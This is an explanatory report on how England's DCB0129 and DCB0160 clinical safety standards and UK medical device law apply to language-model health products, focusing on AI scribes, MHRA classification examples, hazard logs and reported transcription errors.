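# Language models under UK clinical risk management standards and medical device rules

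## How clinical risk management of health software works in England

Clinical risk management means identifying how health software could harm a patient, judging how serious and how likely that harm is, and reducing the risk to a level that a named person will sign for. In England, two standards govern this work. DCB0129 sets the duties of manufacturers, the organisations that develop the software, and DCB0160 sets the duties of the hospitals, general practices and care bodies that deploy and use it. DCB stands for Data Coordination Board, the committee that accepted both standards for publication. The standards apply to patient record systems, prescribing systems and other health software, now including products built on language models (AI systems that generate text). Medical device law also applies to software with a medical purpose.

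The standards date from 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Older documents call DCB0129, the manufacturers' standard, ISB 0129 or SCCI 0129, as noted in *DCB 0129, Clinical Risk Management* by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to apply it. The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, came out in 2018, years before language models could draft a usable clinic letter. NHS England's official entry for DCB0129, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), gives its effective date as 1 July 2018 and describes one large change, which brought medical devices into the standards' scope for the first time. NHS England consulted on revising both standards until September 2026.

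### The steps from plan to release

Each standard consists of a specification, which lists requirements, and implementation guidance, which interprets them. Organisations are responsible for deciding how to meet the requirements, according to *Clinical risk management standards*, the NHS page that introduces both standards. So the specification sets out which judgements must be made and who must approve them, but it does not set a pass mark for safety or a required level of accuracy.

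The manufacturer first appoints a clinical safety officer, a qualified clinician with current professional registration who also knows risk management. The officer oversees the rest of the process and approves the main documents. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's daily work may include running hazard workshops, assessing the evidence that the team has dealt with a risk, and writing or reviewing documents. The organisation deploying the software also needs its own clinical safety officer.

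The team then writes a clinical risk management plan, which describes what the software does, who will use it and where, names the people responsible, and sets the criteria for an acceptable risk. It matters that the criteria are set before the hazards are identified, because a team that already knows its hazards will be tempted to choose criteria that those hazards meet. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, this work starts at the earliest stage of development, and evidence accumulates from then on.

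The team then looks for hazards, which are ways the software could harm a patient. Clinicians, engineers and people who know the ward go through the software function by function and consider how each could cause harm, both when the software works as designed and when it fails. For example, a dose could be wrong, missing, late or attached to another patient's record. The team enters each hazard as a row in a running record called the hazard log.

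For each hazard the team rates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and reads a risk rating off a matrix. The specification leaves the exact criteria to each plan. A typical matrix appears in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a published log for the shared data definitions that let health systems in the UK exchange records:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
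| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A risk rated 5 is unacceptable, and the team must eliminate or control a hazard rated 4. A 3 is undesirable and tolerable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. Severity depends on the number of patients harmed as well as the injury, so one death is Major and several deaths are Catastrophic. The likelihood categories have no numerical definitions. Medium means "possible", and Low means that the harm could occur but on the great majority of occasions will not. Two careful teams could therefore easily assign the same evidence to adjacent likelihood categories.

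If the first rating is too high, the team adds controls, which may be design changes, tests, training or changes to how staff work. The team checks that each control is in place and effective, then rates the hazard again to get the residual risk. If the residual risk still fails the criteria and nobody can find a practicable way to lower it, the manufacturer has to decide whether the software's clinical benefit outweighs it.

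All of this goes into the clinical safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The manufacturer summarises the case in a report, which the clinical safety officer approves. The manufacturer also reviews the whole file before release, then gives the report and the hazard log to the customer.

Under DCB0160, the hospital must check that the manufacturer has complied with DCB0129, consider how its own staff will use the product, and reassess the risks for that setting. The adopters' edition of *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* adds that an organisation should not adopt a technology that fails the standards. Some risks are left to the hospital by design. The Professional Record Standards Body wrote a national standard for referral letters, and its *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*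 sorted most of the remaining risks into those that the drafting had reduced and those passed, with guidance, to whoever implemented the standard. Similarly, the manufacturer of a commercial product can list "the user checks the output" as a control in its log, and the hospital is then responsible for making sure that users do so.

After release, both organisations must collect and review incidents and safety concerns, and ask whether any undermines the safety case. When someone modifies the system, the process starts again for the modification. The process ends only when the organisation takes the software out of use, and that step must be assessed too.

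### One row of a hazard log

A real prescribing error illustrates the log's purpose. HSIB, then the national body for healthcare safety investigations, examined the case of a child weighing 15.2 kg who needed dalteparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 100 units per kilogram twice a day. The prescriber correctly calculated the dose by hand as 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500. The order in the hospital's electronic prescribing system went through at 15,000 units because the prescriber had not manually changed the dose, as the system required.

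The example row below draws on this case but does not come from any manufacturer's log. Its ratings use the matrix above.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A child receives ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant |
| Cause | The order screen fills in an adult dose by default, and the prescriber does not change it |
| Potential clinical impact | Serious bleeding, permanent disability or death |
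| Existing controls | Prescriber's training; pharmacist's review; second nurse's check before the injection |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Additional controls | Design: no default dose for children; the system calculates the dose from the recorded weight and blocks any order above a maximum per kilogram. Test: testers try the rule at the limits of every weight band. Training: prescribers practise a child's order before go-live |
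| Residual risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Owner and status | Manufacturer's clinical safety officer; closed once the test report is on file |

The severity stays at Major because the new controls make the overdose less likely but no less harmful. The likelihood has to fall two steps, to "very low", before the rating changes, because the matrix still gives a 3 at Low. The team therefore needs good reason to write "very low". It has one here because testers can try the block at every weight, and a rule that stops a dose of 15,000 units once will stop it every time.

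A reviewer could still contest the row. A wrong default is present on every children's ward that uses the system, so it might harm several patients before anyone noticed. That would make the severity Catastrophic and raise the residual rating back to 3.

Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that the question of what belongs in the existing controls column comes up at each of the more than 25 courses the firm runs each year. The implementation guidance describes existing controls as measures that are in place now and will remain after the software goes live. Read literally, this makes the dose block an existing control on the day it goes live, so the initial risk drops to 2 although the hazard has not changed. Safehand avoids this by treating only what the clinical setting already provides, such as training and normal practice, as existing controls, and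 everything else as additional. The row above follows that convention, but other organisations do it differently, so initial ratings in logs from different organisations are hardly comparable. The residual rating is the better guide, and the decision to go live is based on it.

### What the law requires

Official pages differ slightly on the legal status of the standards. *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service calls it legally required. For the current versions, the statute is weaker than these descriptions suggest.

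Both are "information standards" under section 250 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2012*. In the wording that took effect in April 2013, four groups had to "have regard to" such a standard: the Secretary of State, the national NHS board, public bodies with health or adult social care functions, and private providers working under arrangements with those bodies. Having regard to a standard means taking it seriously and departing from it only for a reason. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* says that providers had this duty but did not have to comply if they could justify not doing so.

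Software companies were not among the four groups, so the section did not bind the manufacturers for whom DCB0129 set out duties. The pressure on them to comply came through their customers. The NHS Standard Contract requires the standards, according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which succeeded HSIB. A manufacturer without a safety case should therefore find that no hospital will buy its software. This depends on hospitals checking, however, and HSSIB found no national enforcement to back up their checks.

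Parliament has since strengthened section 250 twice. Section 95 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*, in force since 7 July 2025, replaced "have regard to" with "must comply" for everyone to whom a standard applies, with a partial exception for the Secretary of State. It extended section 250 to private providers that must register with the Care Quality Commission, the inspectorate for health and social care. It also lets the Secretary of State demand records that show compliance and requires every information standard to specify who it applies to.

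The later change, section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, added the "relevant IT provider" to the list. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the section into force on 5 February 2026. The definition, in the part of the 2012 Act headed *Health and adult social care services*, covers anyone involved in marketing, supplying or otherwise making available information technology for care in England, whether for payment or free. HCR Law's *HealthTech regulation* (2026) explains that if the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to suspect that a supplier is not complying, he or she can serve a notice giving it 28 days to put things right, and can publish a statement of the suspicion once the supplier has had a chance to respond.

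None of this yet applies to the 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, because the duty to comply covers only standards published under the amended section, as the NHS page *Information standards for health and care* explains. Kemp (2025), writing for members of a diagnostics trade association, says that providers must continue to have regard to older standards until they are revoked or republished. NHS England confirms that this applies to bodies with health and care functions for both DCB standards, and says that future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers. In the April 2025 committee debate, recorded in Hansard's *Draft Health and Social Care Information Standards (Procedure) Regulations 2025* (2025), the Conservative spokesman worried that the new regime covered only future standards, so existing ones might need revision before they became binding. His example was the standard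 on accessible information, but the same concern applies to clinical safety.

A hospital that ignores DCB0160 today is probably in breach of its contract. If a hospital departs from the standard for a good reason and records that reason, it has probably not broken section 250.

Section 250 concerns care in, or in relation to, England. According to the debate on the procedure regulations, they too have effects only in England, although they extend to England and Wales in law. Section 250 does not require a health board in Cardiff or Glasgow to ask for a DCB0129 safety case, though the board may choose to. Medical device law, by contrast, covers the whole United Kingdom, with separate rules for Northern Ireland.

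### Medical device law, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

Device law rests on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Whether it applies to a product depends on the intended purpose, which is what the manufacturer claims for the product in its labelling, instructions and promotion. Manufacturers usually certify Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, themselves, while higher classes need a certificate from an Approved Body, an organisation authorised to assess devices. Prescribing software is a borderline case. HSSIB gives complex dose calculations and warnings about drug interactions as functions that may make such a system a medical device. The weight-based calculation in the illustrative row might raise the question, although multiplying a weight by 100 is not complex. Since 2018, a product can fall under both device law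 and DCB0129, and HSSIB found that some manufacturers follow device rules even though their prescribing systems are not registered as devices.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service lists its 2019 edition as a requirement for device developers in addition to DCB0129. Its process closely resembles that of DCB0129. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its annexes split that probability into two factors, $P = P_1 \times P_2$. In the dalteparin example, $P_1$ is the chance that a tenfold dose reaches a child and $P_2$ is the chance that the dose then causes injury. The standard also ranks controls, with safer design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. Removing the default dose is therefore a better control than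 warning prescribers about it.

IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software, from planning and design through testing, release and maintenance. Software is class A if a failure could not cause injury, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more documentation. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail with a probability of 1, because nobody has a dependable way to estimate how often software fails. The DCB matrix, by contrast, requires a likelihood for every hazard. IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for components that the manufacturer did not develop under its rules. The manufacturer must list these components, state what it needs from each, review any published list of known faults, and assess the effect when a component changes.

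### What is different about a language model

A language model writes text one piece at a time. Each piece, called a token, is a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a score $z_i$ to each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The number $T$ is called the temperature. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks others more often. After "aspirin 75", nearly all the probability falls on "mg". After "chest pain for the past", it may be spread over several tokens, and a different draw there can change the rest of the letter. The same consultation can therefore produce two different notes, a property called nondeterminism.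 Setting the temperature to zero reduces nondeterminism but may not remove it, because small rounding differences sometimes change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. Those differences can depend on what else the server is processing.

The model works from a prompt, which is all the text it receives. In a clinical product, the prompt usually combines instructions that the manufacturer wrote and the user never sees ("write a letter to the GP, list all medicines") with material from the current case, such as the transcript of a consultation. The instructions control much of what program code controls in other software, but they are ordinary sentences, and a small change of wording can alter outputs in ways that nobody intended. The rest of the prompt is open-ended, since a transcript can contain anything said in the consultation, whereas a prescribing system accepts set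 inputs such as a weight, a drug and a dose.

Few health software companies train their own language model. Most send requests over the internet to a foundation model, a general-purpose model from a third party. They typically cannot inspect its training data or trace an error to a line of code and correct it, and the supplier decides when to update or retire a version. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer is the company that makes the clinical product, so that company must produce the safety case even when it did not make the model that writes the text. The new definition of a relevant IT provider looks wide enough to include the foundation model's supplier, at least where the supplier offers the model for use in care. But a standard would have to specify such suppliers before it could bind them, and the present standards do not bind them.

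### What the standards assume about software

Both standards make assumptions about software that are implicit in their method, not set out as a theory. The overdose row illustrates these assumptions.

The testers in this row tried the dose block and it worked, so the log can cite their report for as long as the code stays the same. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a passed test shows only one of many possible results, and evidence that a control works has to be a rate. The likelihood scale uses terms such as "possible" and "could occur", which give a team little help in turning a rate into a category.

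A team can also list a prescribing system's functions and check each one for hazards. This works only if the list is short enough to finish. When a system takes in and produces free text, it is much harder to know when the search for hazards is complete.

The standards also assume that the manufacturer knows when its product has changed. Conventional software changes when its maker issues a release, which is the natural time to reopen the hazard log. This assumption was already becoming less reliable before language models arrived. One reason NHS England gives for its review is that developers have moved from building a system in a single sequence to changing it in short, continuous cycles. It separately lists artificial intelligence as a source of risks that the current standards "do not adequately address".

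Clinical risk management under the standards continues after a system is first approved. DCB0160 covers the deployment of a "new or modified" system, and the official entry for DCB0129 is aimed at staff responsible for "development and modification". Under the guidance, developers and adopters should both plan how they will monitor risk from deployment through maintenance to decommissioning. The *UK Core Hazard Log* describes itself as a living document, and the clinical safety officer approves every version. Organisations commonly complete a safety case for go-live and never reopen it, but the text does not support this practice.

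The weak point in both standards is the trigger for reassessment. The work restarts when somebody modifies the system or reports a concern, and either way a person must have noticed something. If a supplier updates a foundation model overnight, the letters the system produces may change even if neither the manufacturer nor the hospital has changed anything.

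## When a language model product counts as a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer claims it does, but DCB0129 applies to health software regardless of those claims. Manufacturers of two products that run the same code can therefore have different legal duties. This matters for language models because one model can transcribe, summarise, suggest codes and propose a diagnosis, and the manufacturer chooses which of those uses to advertise. Ambient scribes, which official documents also call ambient voice technology (AVT), record a consultation and draft notes or letters from it. They have raised the hardest questions under device law.

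### The test of intended purpose

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a medical device as an instrument, software or other article intended for certain purposes when used on or for people. The purposes most relevant to software are the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. The regulations take the intended purpose from "the data supplied by the manufacturer", so a website or sales brochure is evidence of whether a product is legally a medical device.

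The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies the medical purpose test to AI scribes. Software is not a medical device just because it is used in a clinic, and including a language model neither makes it one nor rules it out. Software that reproduces a medical text on screen has no medical purpose of its own, even if a doctor relies on the text to make a diagnosis. Software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts has none either, even if the summary helps them make decisions.

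In its examples, the MHRA applies the test using a list of purposes that includes "prediction" and "prognosis". Those words come from the EU regulation, which applies in Northern Ireland, and are missing from the British definition that the MHRA quotes a few pages earlier. The difference in wording probably matters little in practice, because the MHRA's earlier guidance, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, had already listed prediction and prognosis as forms of diagnosis.

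### What each class triggers

Medical devices in Great Britain fall into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. The MHRA considers two classification rules most relevant to scribes. Rule 10 puts a device in Class IIa if its maker intends it to "allow direct diagnosis", and in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs and changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts all other active devices, including software, in Class I.

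A device allows direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself or provides decisive information for one, or if somebody claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that estimates from a consultation how likely the patient is to have a disease. If clinicians are meant to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment, the scribe belongs in Class IIa.

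The main increase in cost comes between Class I and Class IIa, because an Approved Body must certify a Class IIa product before it goes on sale. For Class I, the manufacturer certifies the product itself and registers it with the MHRA, and no outside examination is required. In every class, the manufacturer must monitor the device in use and report serious incidents.

Class I status is a weak guarantee of accuracy. The class includes bandages and examination lights as well as some AI tools, and Fortune (2025) reported that one of these tools produced a false diagnosis. A clinician should check such a tool's output before it enters the patient's record, but the practice apparently let the errors into the record.

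### How summarising scribes lost device status

Until July 2026, official guidance treated a scribe that summarised consultations as a probable medical device. In its mental health guidance, the MHRA asked whether a product had a medical purpose and enough functionality. It defined medical purpose broadly, including anything intended as part of the "process involved in the management of mental ill health". Hardian Health's *Regulation of Digital Mental Health Technologies* explains that an AI listener that summarised consultations counted as high functionality because it processed data with AI. Such a product was a device if it also had a medical purpose.

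NHS England took the same position in the first version of its own guidance, dated 27 April 2025 according to its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025). Products that only generated transcripts were "likely not medical devices", while those that used generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device", as quoted in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Analinkumar and McCarron (2025) concluded from this that any output other than a verbatim transcript would make the product a device if healthcare professionals used that output for a medical purpose, for instance by consulting it in the record when making a diagnosis.

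That reading depends on what clinicians do with the summary, whereas the statutory definition is based on the manufacturer's claims for the product, so the 2025 position was arguably always open to challenge.

NHS England nevertheless hardened its April position within weeks. On 9 June 2025, its national chief clinical information officer wrote that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", in a letter that Sky News obtained and Newsio (2025) reproduced in part. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, practices should not use a scribe that fails NHS standards and should treat Class I status as the minimum for any scribe that summarises. NHS England thus required in June what had been "likely" in April, although the law had not changed. Liability for a non-compliant product would rest with "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or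 individual clinicians", according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). In October, NHS England made Class I registration a condition of joining its new list of suppliers, according to the notice for its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025).

At the same time, however, the government announced a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare and asked it to look at speeding up access to scribes, "with regulatory uncertainty currently holding the tech back" (*New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*).

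Under the MHRA's scribe guidance, published on 29 July 2026, a product intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes, for a clinician to review, is not a medical device. NHS England issued a third version of its own guidance on the same day and now refers readers to the MHRA on whether a product is a medical device.

The 2002 regulations did not change. The MHRA warns that its guidance is not a definitive statement of the law, and a court could interpret the definition of a medical device differently. But a manufacturer whose product closely matches one of the MHRA's examples has little reason to fear MHRA enforcement.

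### The MHRA's nine examples

The guidance works through nine products, five outside device law and four inside it.

| Example | What the product does | What decides its status | Device? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | Adds nothing to what was said; clinician reviews | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | Adds nothing to what was said; clinician reviews before saving | No |
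| 3 | Turns a transcript or summary into structured data, such as a medication list | Reorganises information and may flag missing data; clinician confirms | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes | Matches terms that someone actually spoke; deduces nothing | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record | Presents existing information; clinician reviews | No |
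| 6 | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" | Suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatments, despite disclaimers | Yes |
| 7 | Summarises, exactly as in example 2 | Manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts to the record and orders tests | Makes clinical decisions and acts on them without a clinician | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from speech and test results | Also suggests diagnoses for the clinician to review | Yes |

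The scribes in examples 2 and 7 have the same function, but the manufacturer in example 7 says its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". That claim is the only difference, and it makes the product a device. The MHRA does not assign a class to any of the nine examples, but a claim to support diagnostic tasks is one of the routes into Class IIa. Read literally, the rules would take this scribe from no device regulation straight to Class IIa, which requires an Approved Body. The manufacturer could presumably reverse this by withdrawing the claim everywhere it appears.

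The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) points out that the rule gives companies an incentive to sell their scribes as passive transcribers, since they then avoid a process that a company selling a "clinical assistant" must complete. The rule can still be defended, because a clinician who has read that a summary guides diagnosis will rely on it more, and the law holds the manufacturer responsible for encouraging that reliance.

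Example 5 is closer to examples 8 and 9 than it appears in the table, because a language model could do all three jobs with much the same material. The product in example 5 reads the conversation and the record, then drafts a discharge summary of what the clinicians already know or have decided. The product in example 9 drafts a report from similar sources and then proposes diagnoses, with little or no reasoning for the clinician to check. It is a device even though a clinician reviews the report. Clinician review is part of the reason the first five products fall outside device law, but it is not enough to exclude a product that recommends something new.

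In example 8, no clinician reviews the output. The product saves the transcript to the record, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. Because the MHRA combines these functions in one example, it is unclear whether a scribe that files unreviewed notes but orders nothing is a medical device. Such a scribe doesn't meet the condition of clinician review in the first five examples, but filing a note is not obviously diagnosis or treatment. Hospitals may well encounter this kind of product, because skipping the review is an easy way to save more time.

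Staying within example 4 is harder for a language model than for older software. Suppose a patient describes chest pain that comes on when walking uphill and stops at rest, and nobody in the room says "angina". To stay within the example, a product must not suggest the code for angina. Software that matches keywords wouldn't suggest it anyway, but a language model can easily infer angina from the description, so the manufacturer has to stop it from doing so.

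Example 3 raises a similar difficulty, because the product may remind the clinician about "potentially missing data". A reminder that the allergy field is empty is administrative, but a reminder to ask about family history of heart disease after a conversation about chest pain is close to clinical advice. The third version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is more cautious and asks suppliers to minimise the risk of users instructing a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially where the scribe is not a registered device.

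### Disclaimers, hallucinations and new features

A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not keep a product outside device law if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations and online advertisements. The manufacturer in example 6 states that its product gives no clinical recommendations and warns in the user interface that the insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The product is still a device because the manufacturer advertises "insight generation" in its sales material. The MHRA regards warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to try safer design and other protective measures first, the same order as in ISO 14971.

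The MHRA accepts that a product built on generative AI will sometimes work outside its intended purpose, with or without prompting from the user. Neither a hallucination (content that the source material does not support) nor misuse by itself gives the product a new purpose. For example, a summarising scribe does not become a diagnostic device because it once invents a diagnosis. However, the MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present the product.

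It is unclear how far this expectation extends. Tests can measure how often a scribe produces unprompted diagnoses, but the MHRA does not set a rate at which a stated purpose of "summary only" would stop being credible. It also says the guidance does not cover how to approach products that are not devices. So if a non-device scribe regularly produces clinical advice that nobody asked for, the practical way to address it is probably through the manufacturer's and the hospital's hazard logs.

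The MHRA tells manufacturers to consider the device regulations with every change to a product, because one that enters the market without a medical purpose may acquire one later. It notes that the flexible underlying technology lets manufacturers add more complex uses quickly. With a language model, the change can be very small. A manufacturer can turn the scribe in example 2 into the one in example 6 without any new program code, by adding "list possible diagnoses at the end" to the prompt and promoting the result.

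NHS England warns that users' free-text instructions may also lead a scribe to produce outputs beyond its intended purpose, even when users do not intend this. It expects suppliers to have guardrails against this, which are technical checks that block or correct outputs outside set limits. Misuse of this kind would not in itself make the product a medical device, but the risk remains.

### The dispute over the guidance

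The Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising is more than administrative work. A scribe must decide what is important enough to keep, and the College describes such tools as "inference machines" that make automated judgements about relevance and meaning. When a doctor later makes a diagnosis from that summary, the College argues, it is hard to deny that the software provides decision support. It also complains that similar technologies may face different rules depending on how companies market them, which fairly describes examples 2 and 7.

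The errors that patients have found support the College's account of the risk. The Next Web recounts cases that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, published in August 2026. In one, the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told that they had nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told the patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Prozac instruction is a hallucination by any ordinary definition, although The Next Web comments that no hallucinated fact misled anyone in these cases.

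All of these errors came from transcribing or summarising, the functions that the MHRA has placed outside device law. There are too few cases to estimate an error rate, and Class I status would not necessarily have prevented the errors, because the manufacturer would have certified its own product. The main protection lost is the manufacturer's duty under device law to investigate errors and to tell the regulator about serious incidents.

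Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that the MHRA's position relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. They also worry about "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it treats as non-essential before transcribing the recording. If a clinically important word is lost this way, a clinician who checks the note against the transcript will not find the error, because the transcript will lack the word too. This worry is reasonable, but ordinary phone calls also compress speech. Judging how much it matters would require measuring how often relevant words disappear.

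Dr Anne Kinderlerer, the College's lead on clinical digital health, warned that under-regulation now risks "a much larger correction further down the line", since failures could destroy confidence and lead to tighter rules. She also fears that the decision will leave the NHS with tools that do not work together. This second concern looks weaker, because NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that any scribe they buy should connect to the patient record, whatever its regulatory status.

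In that letter, the MHRA and NHS England defend the guidance as clear and proportionate to risk, and say that NHS clinicians and patient safety advocates contributed to it. They also remind users that they must review and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care, and they list matters for hospital boards to check, from staff training to contractual rights over model updates. The letter only partly answers the College, and it largely confirms the College's claim that responsibility would fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts.

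The letter also says the guidance reflects a recommendation of the National Commission. The Commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out six weeks later, on 10 September. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government had accepted all 44 recommendations by 6 October.

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, argues more directly in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that most scribes on the market are administrative tools and that treating them as devices was "always a cautionary, interim position". It adds that identical requirements for a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm would be neither proportionate nor coherent. But the requirements were never identical, because NHS England asked only for Class I for scribes, whereas software that allows direct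 diagnosis is at least Class IIa.

techUK also points out that hospitals remain free to demand device status when they buy. That may be hard to use in practice. A supplier can register a product as a device only if the product has a medical purpose, so it would have to make a medical claim to satisfy the buyer, and that claim could push the product into Class IIa.

The MHRA's current reading seems to fit the wording of the 2002 regulations better than the one it replaced, because the definition depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, not on how much a document influences the next doctor. The College is in effect arguing for a different law, and there is still little evidence on risk. *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, from the national safety investigator HSSIB, announces an investigation into scribes in hospitals and describes their implications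 for patient safety as "not fully understood".

### What suppliers claimed in late 2025

The earlier rule had not produced a market of registered devices. The 2026 preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* tried to identify every AI scribe marketed to clinicians in the UK. Between 1 and 15 November 2025, the researchers searched the web, NHS procurement portals, commercial catalogues, vendors' materials and the MHRA's public register. They included products that transcribed or summarised conversations between clinicians and patients, and recorded what each supplier claimed about device registration, data protection and use in the NHS.

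The researchers found 118 products, of which only nine explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. They could definitely match six of those nine to an entry on the MHRA's register. Data protection statements accompanied 88 products but rarely came with supporting evidence. Clinicians had to contact the vendor or book a demonstration to learn more about 51 of the products. Another 46 were clearly available in the UK or to the NHS, 15 were not accessible to UK users, and access was unclear for nine.

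Those four access counts add up to 121, not 118, and the percentages in the abstract also fit a total of 121. The slip is too small to affect the main finding. A more important limit is that the study measured what suppliers said publicly. Some may have registered a product without advertising it, and a product may be on sale without any NHS clinician using it.

Even so, nine in 118 is very low, given that NHS England had said seven months earlier that summarising scribes were likely to be medical devices, and had made Class I status the minimum two months after that. The registry seems to have changed suppliers' behaviour more than the guidance did. When the registry opened in January 2026, it listed 19 suppliers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026), and each had to submit evidence of registration.

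Since July 2026, a missing registration no longer counts against a scribe that only summarises. A buyer now has to read the supplier's claims closely to tell whether the product is a medical device. The preprint suggests those claims will often be incomplete.

### What remains for a scribe outside device law

Under NHS England's guidance, safety requirements apply to every digital product used in the NHS, whether or not it is a medical device. For a scribe in England that is not a medical device, most of the safety assurance therefore comes from DCB0129 and DCB0160. The supplier needs a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case, and the hospital has to assess the risks in its own setting. The supplier does not have to register the product with the MHRA, certify that it meets device law, run a post-market surveillance system or report serious incidents to the regulator.

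The Healthwatch case of the substituted drug would be handled differently depending on whether the scribe was a medical device. If it were, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the error might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health and, if so, report it to the MHRA, which could compare it with reports from other hospitals. With a non-device scribe, the hospital records the error in its local incident system, which feeds a national NHS database, and should tell the supplier. The supplier then has to review the incident under DCB0129 and decide whether its safety case still holds. No regulator has to see that decision, and the current DCB standards are not enforced nationally, as HSSIB found with prescribing systems.

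The gap in oversight is wider in Scotland and Wales, where the MHRA's guidance applies but health boards don't have to ask for a DCB0129 safety case. A summarising scribe there may be neither regulated as a medical device nor covered by a safety case.

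## Writing a hazard log for output that varies

When a scribe falls outside device law, most of the safety argument has to be made in its hazard log. Parts of the log work for a language model much as they do for a prescribing system. A team can still describe how a wrong letter might hurt someone, and a missed allergy is as dangerous in a generated letter as in a typed one. The method works least well when the team has to rate likelihood.

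A language model has an error rate that changes with the patient, the note template and the wording of the prompt, whereas a fault in conventional software is either present or absent. In the January 2026 version of its scribe guidance, NHS England warns that accents, regional dialects and speech disorders can make a transcript less accurate. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient with a communication disability whose AI-generated notes did not match what they had intended to say. The 44 stories Healthwatch collected came from people who chose to respond, and the stories also covered other matters such as consent, so they cannot show how often notes are wrong.

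Khozam (2025), who leads on electronic prescribing at a London NHS trust, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that the DCB standards also assume that "deployment matches testing". That assumption can fail for a scribe when a clinic's patients speak differently from the people in the test recordings.

### Separating hazard, cause and effect

In the hazard column, "the record lists a medicine that the patient does not take" is a better entry than "hallucination", which many teams would probably write first. "Hallucination" is a poor entry because it describes a way for the model to fail and leaves out the danger to the patient. A hallucination can cause this hazard, but so can a misheard drug name or a daughter's remark about her own tablets. The effect is what happens when somebody acts on the record, for example by prescribing a drug that interacts badly with one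 the patient really takes.

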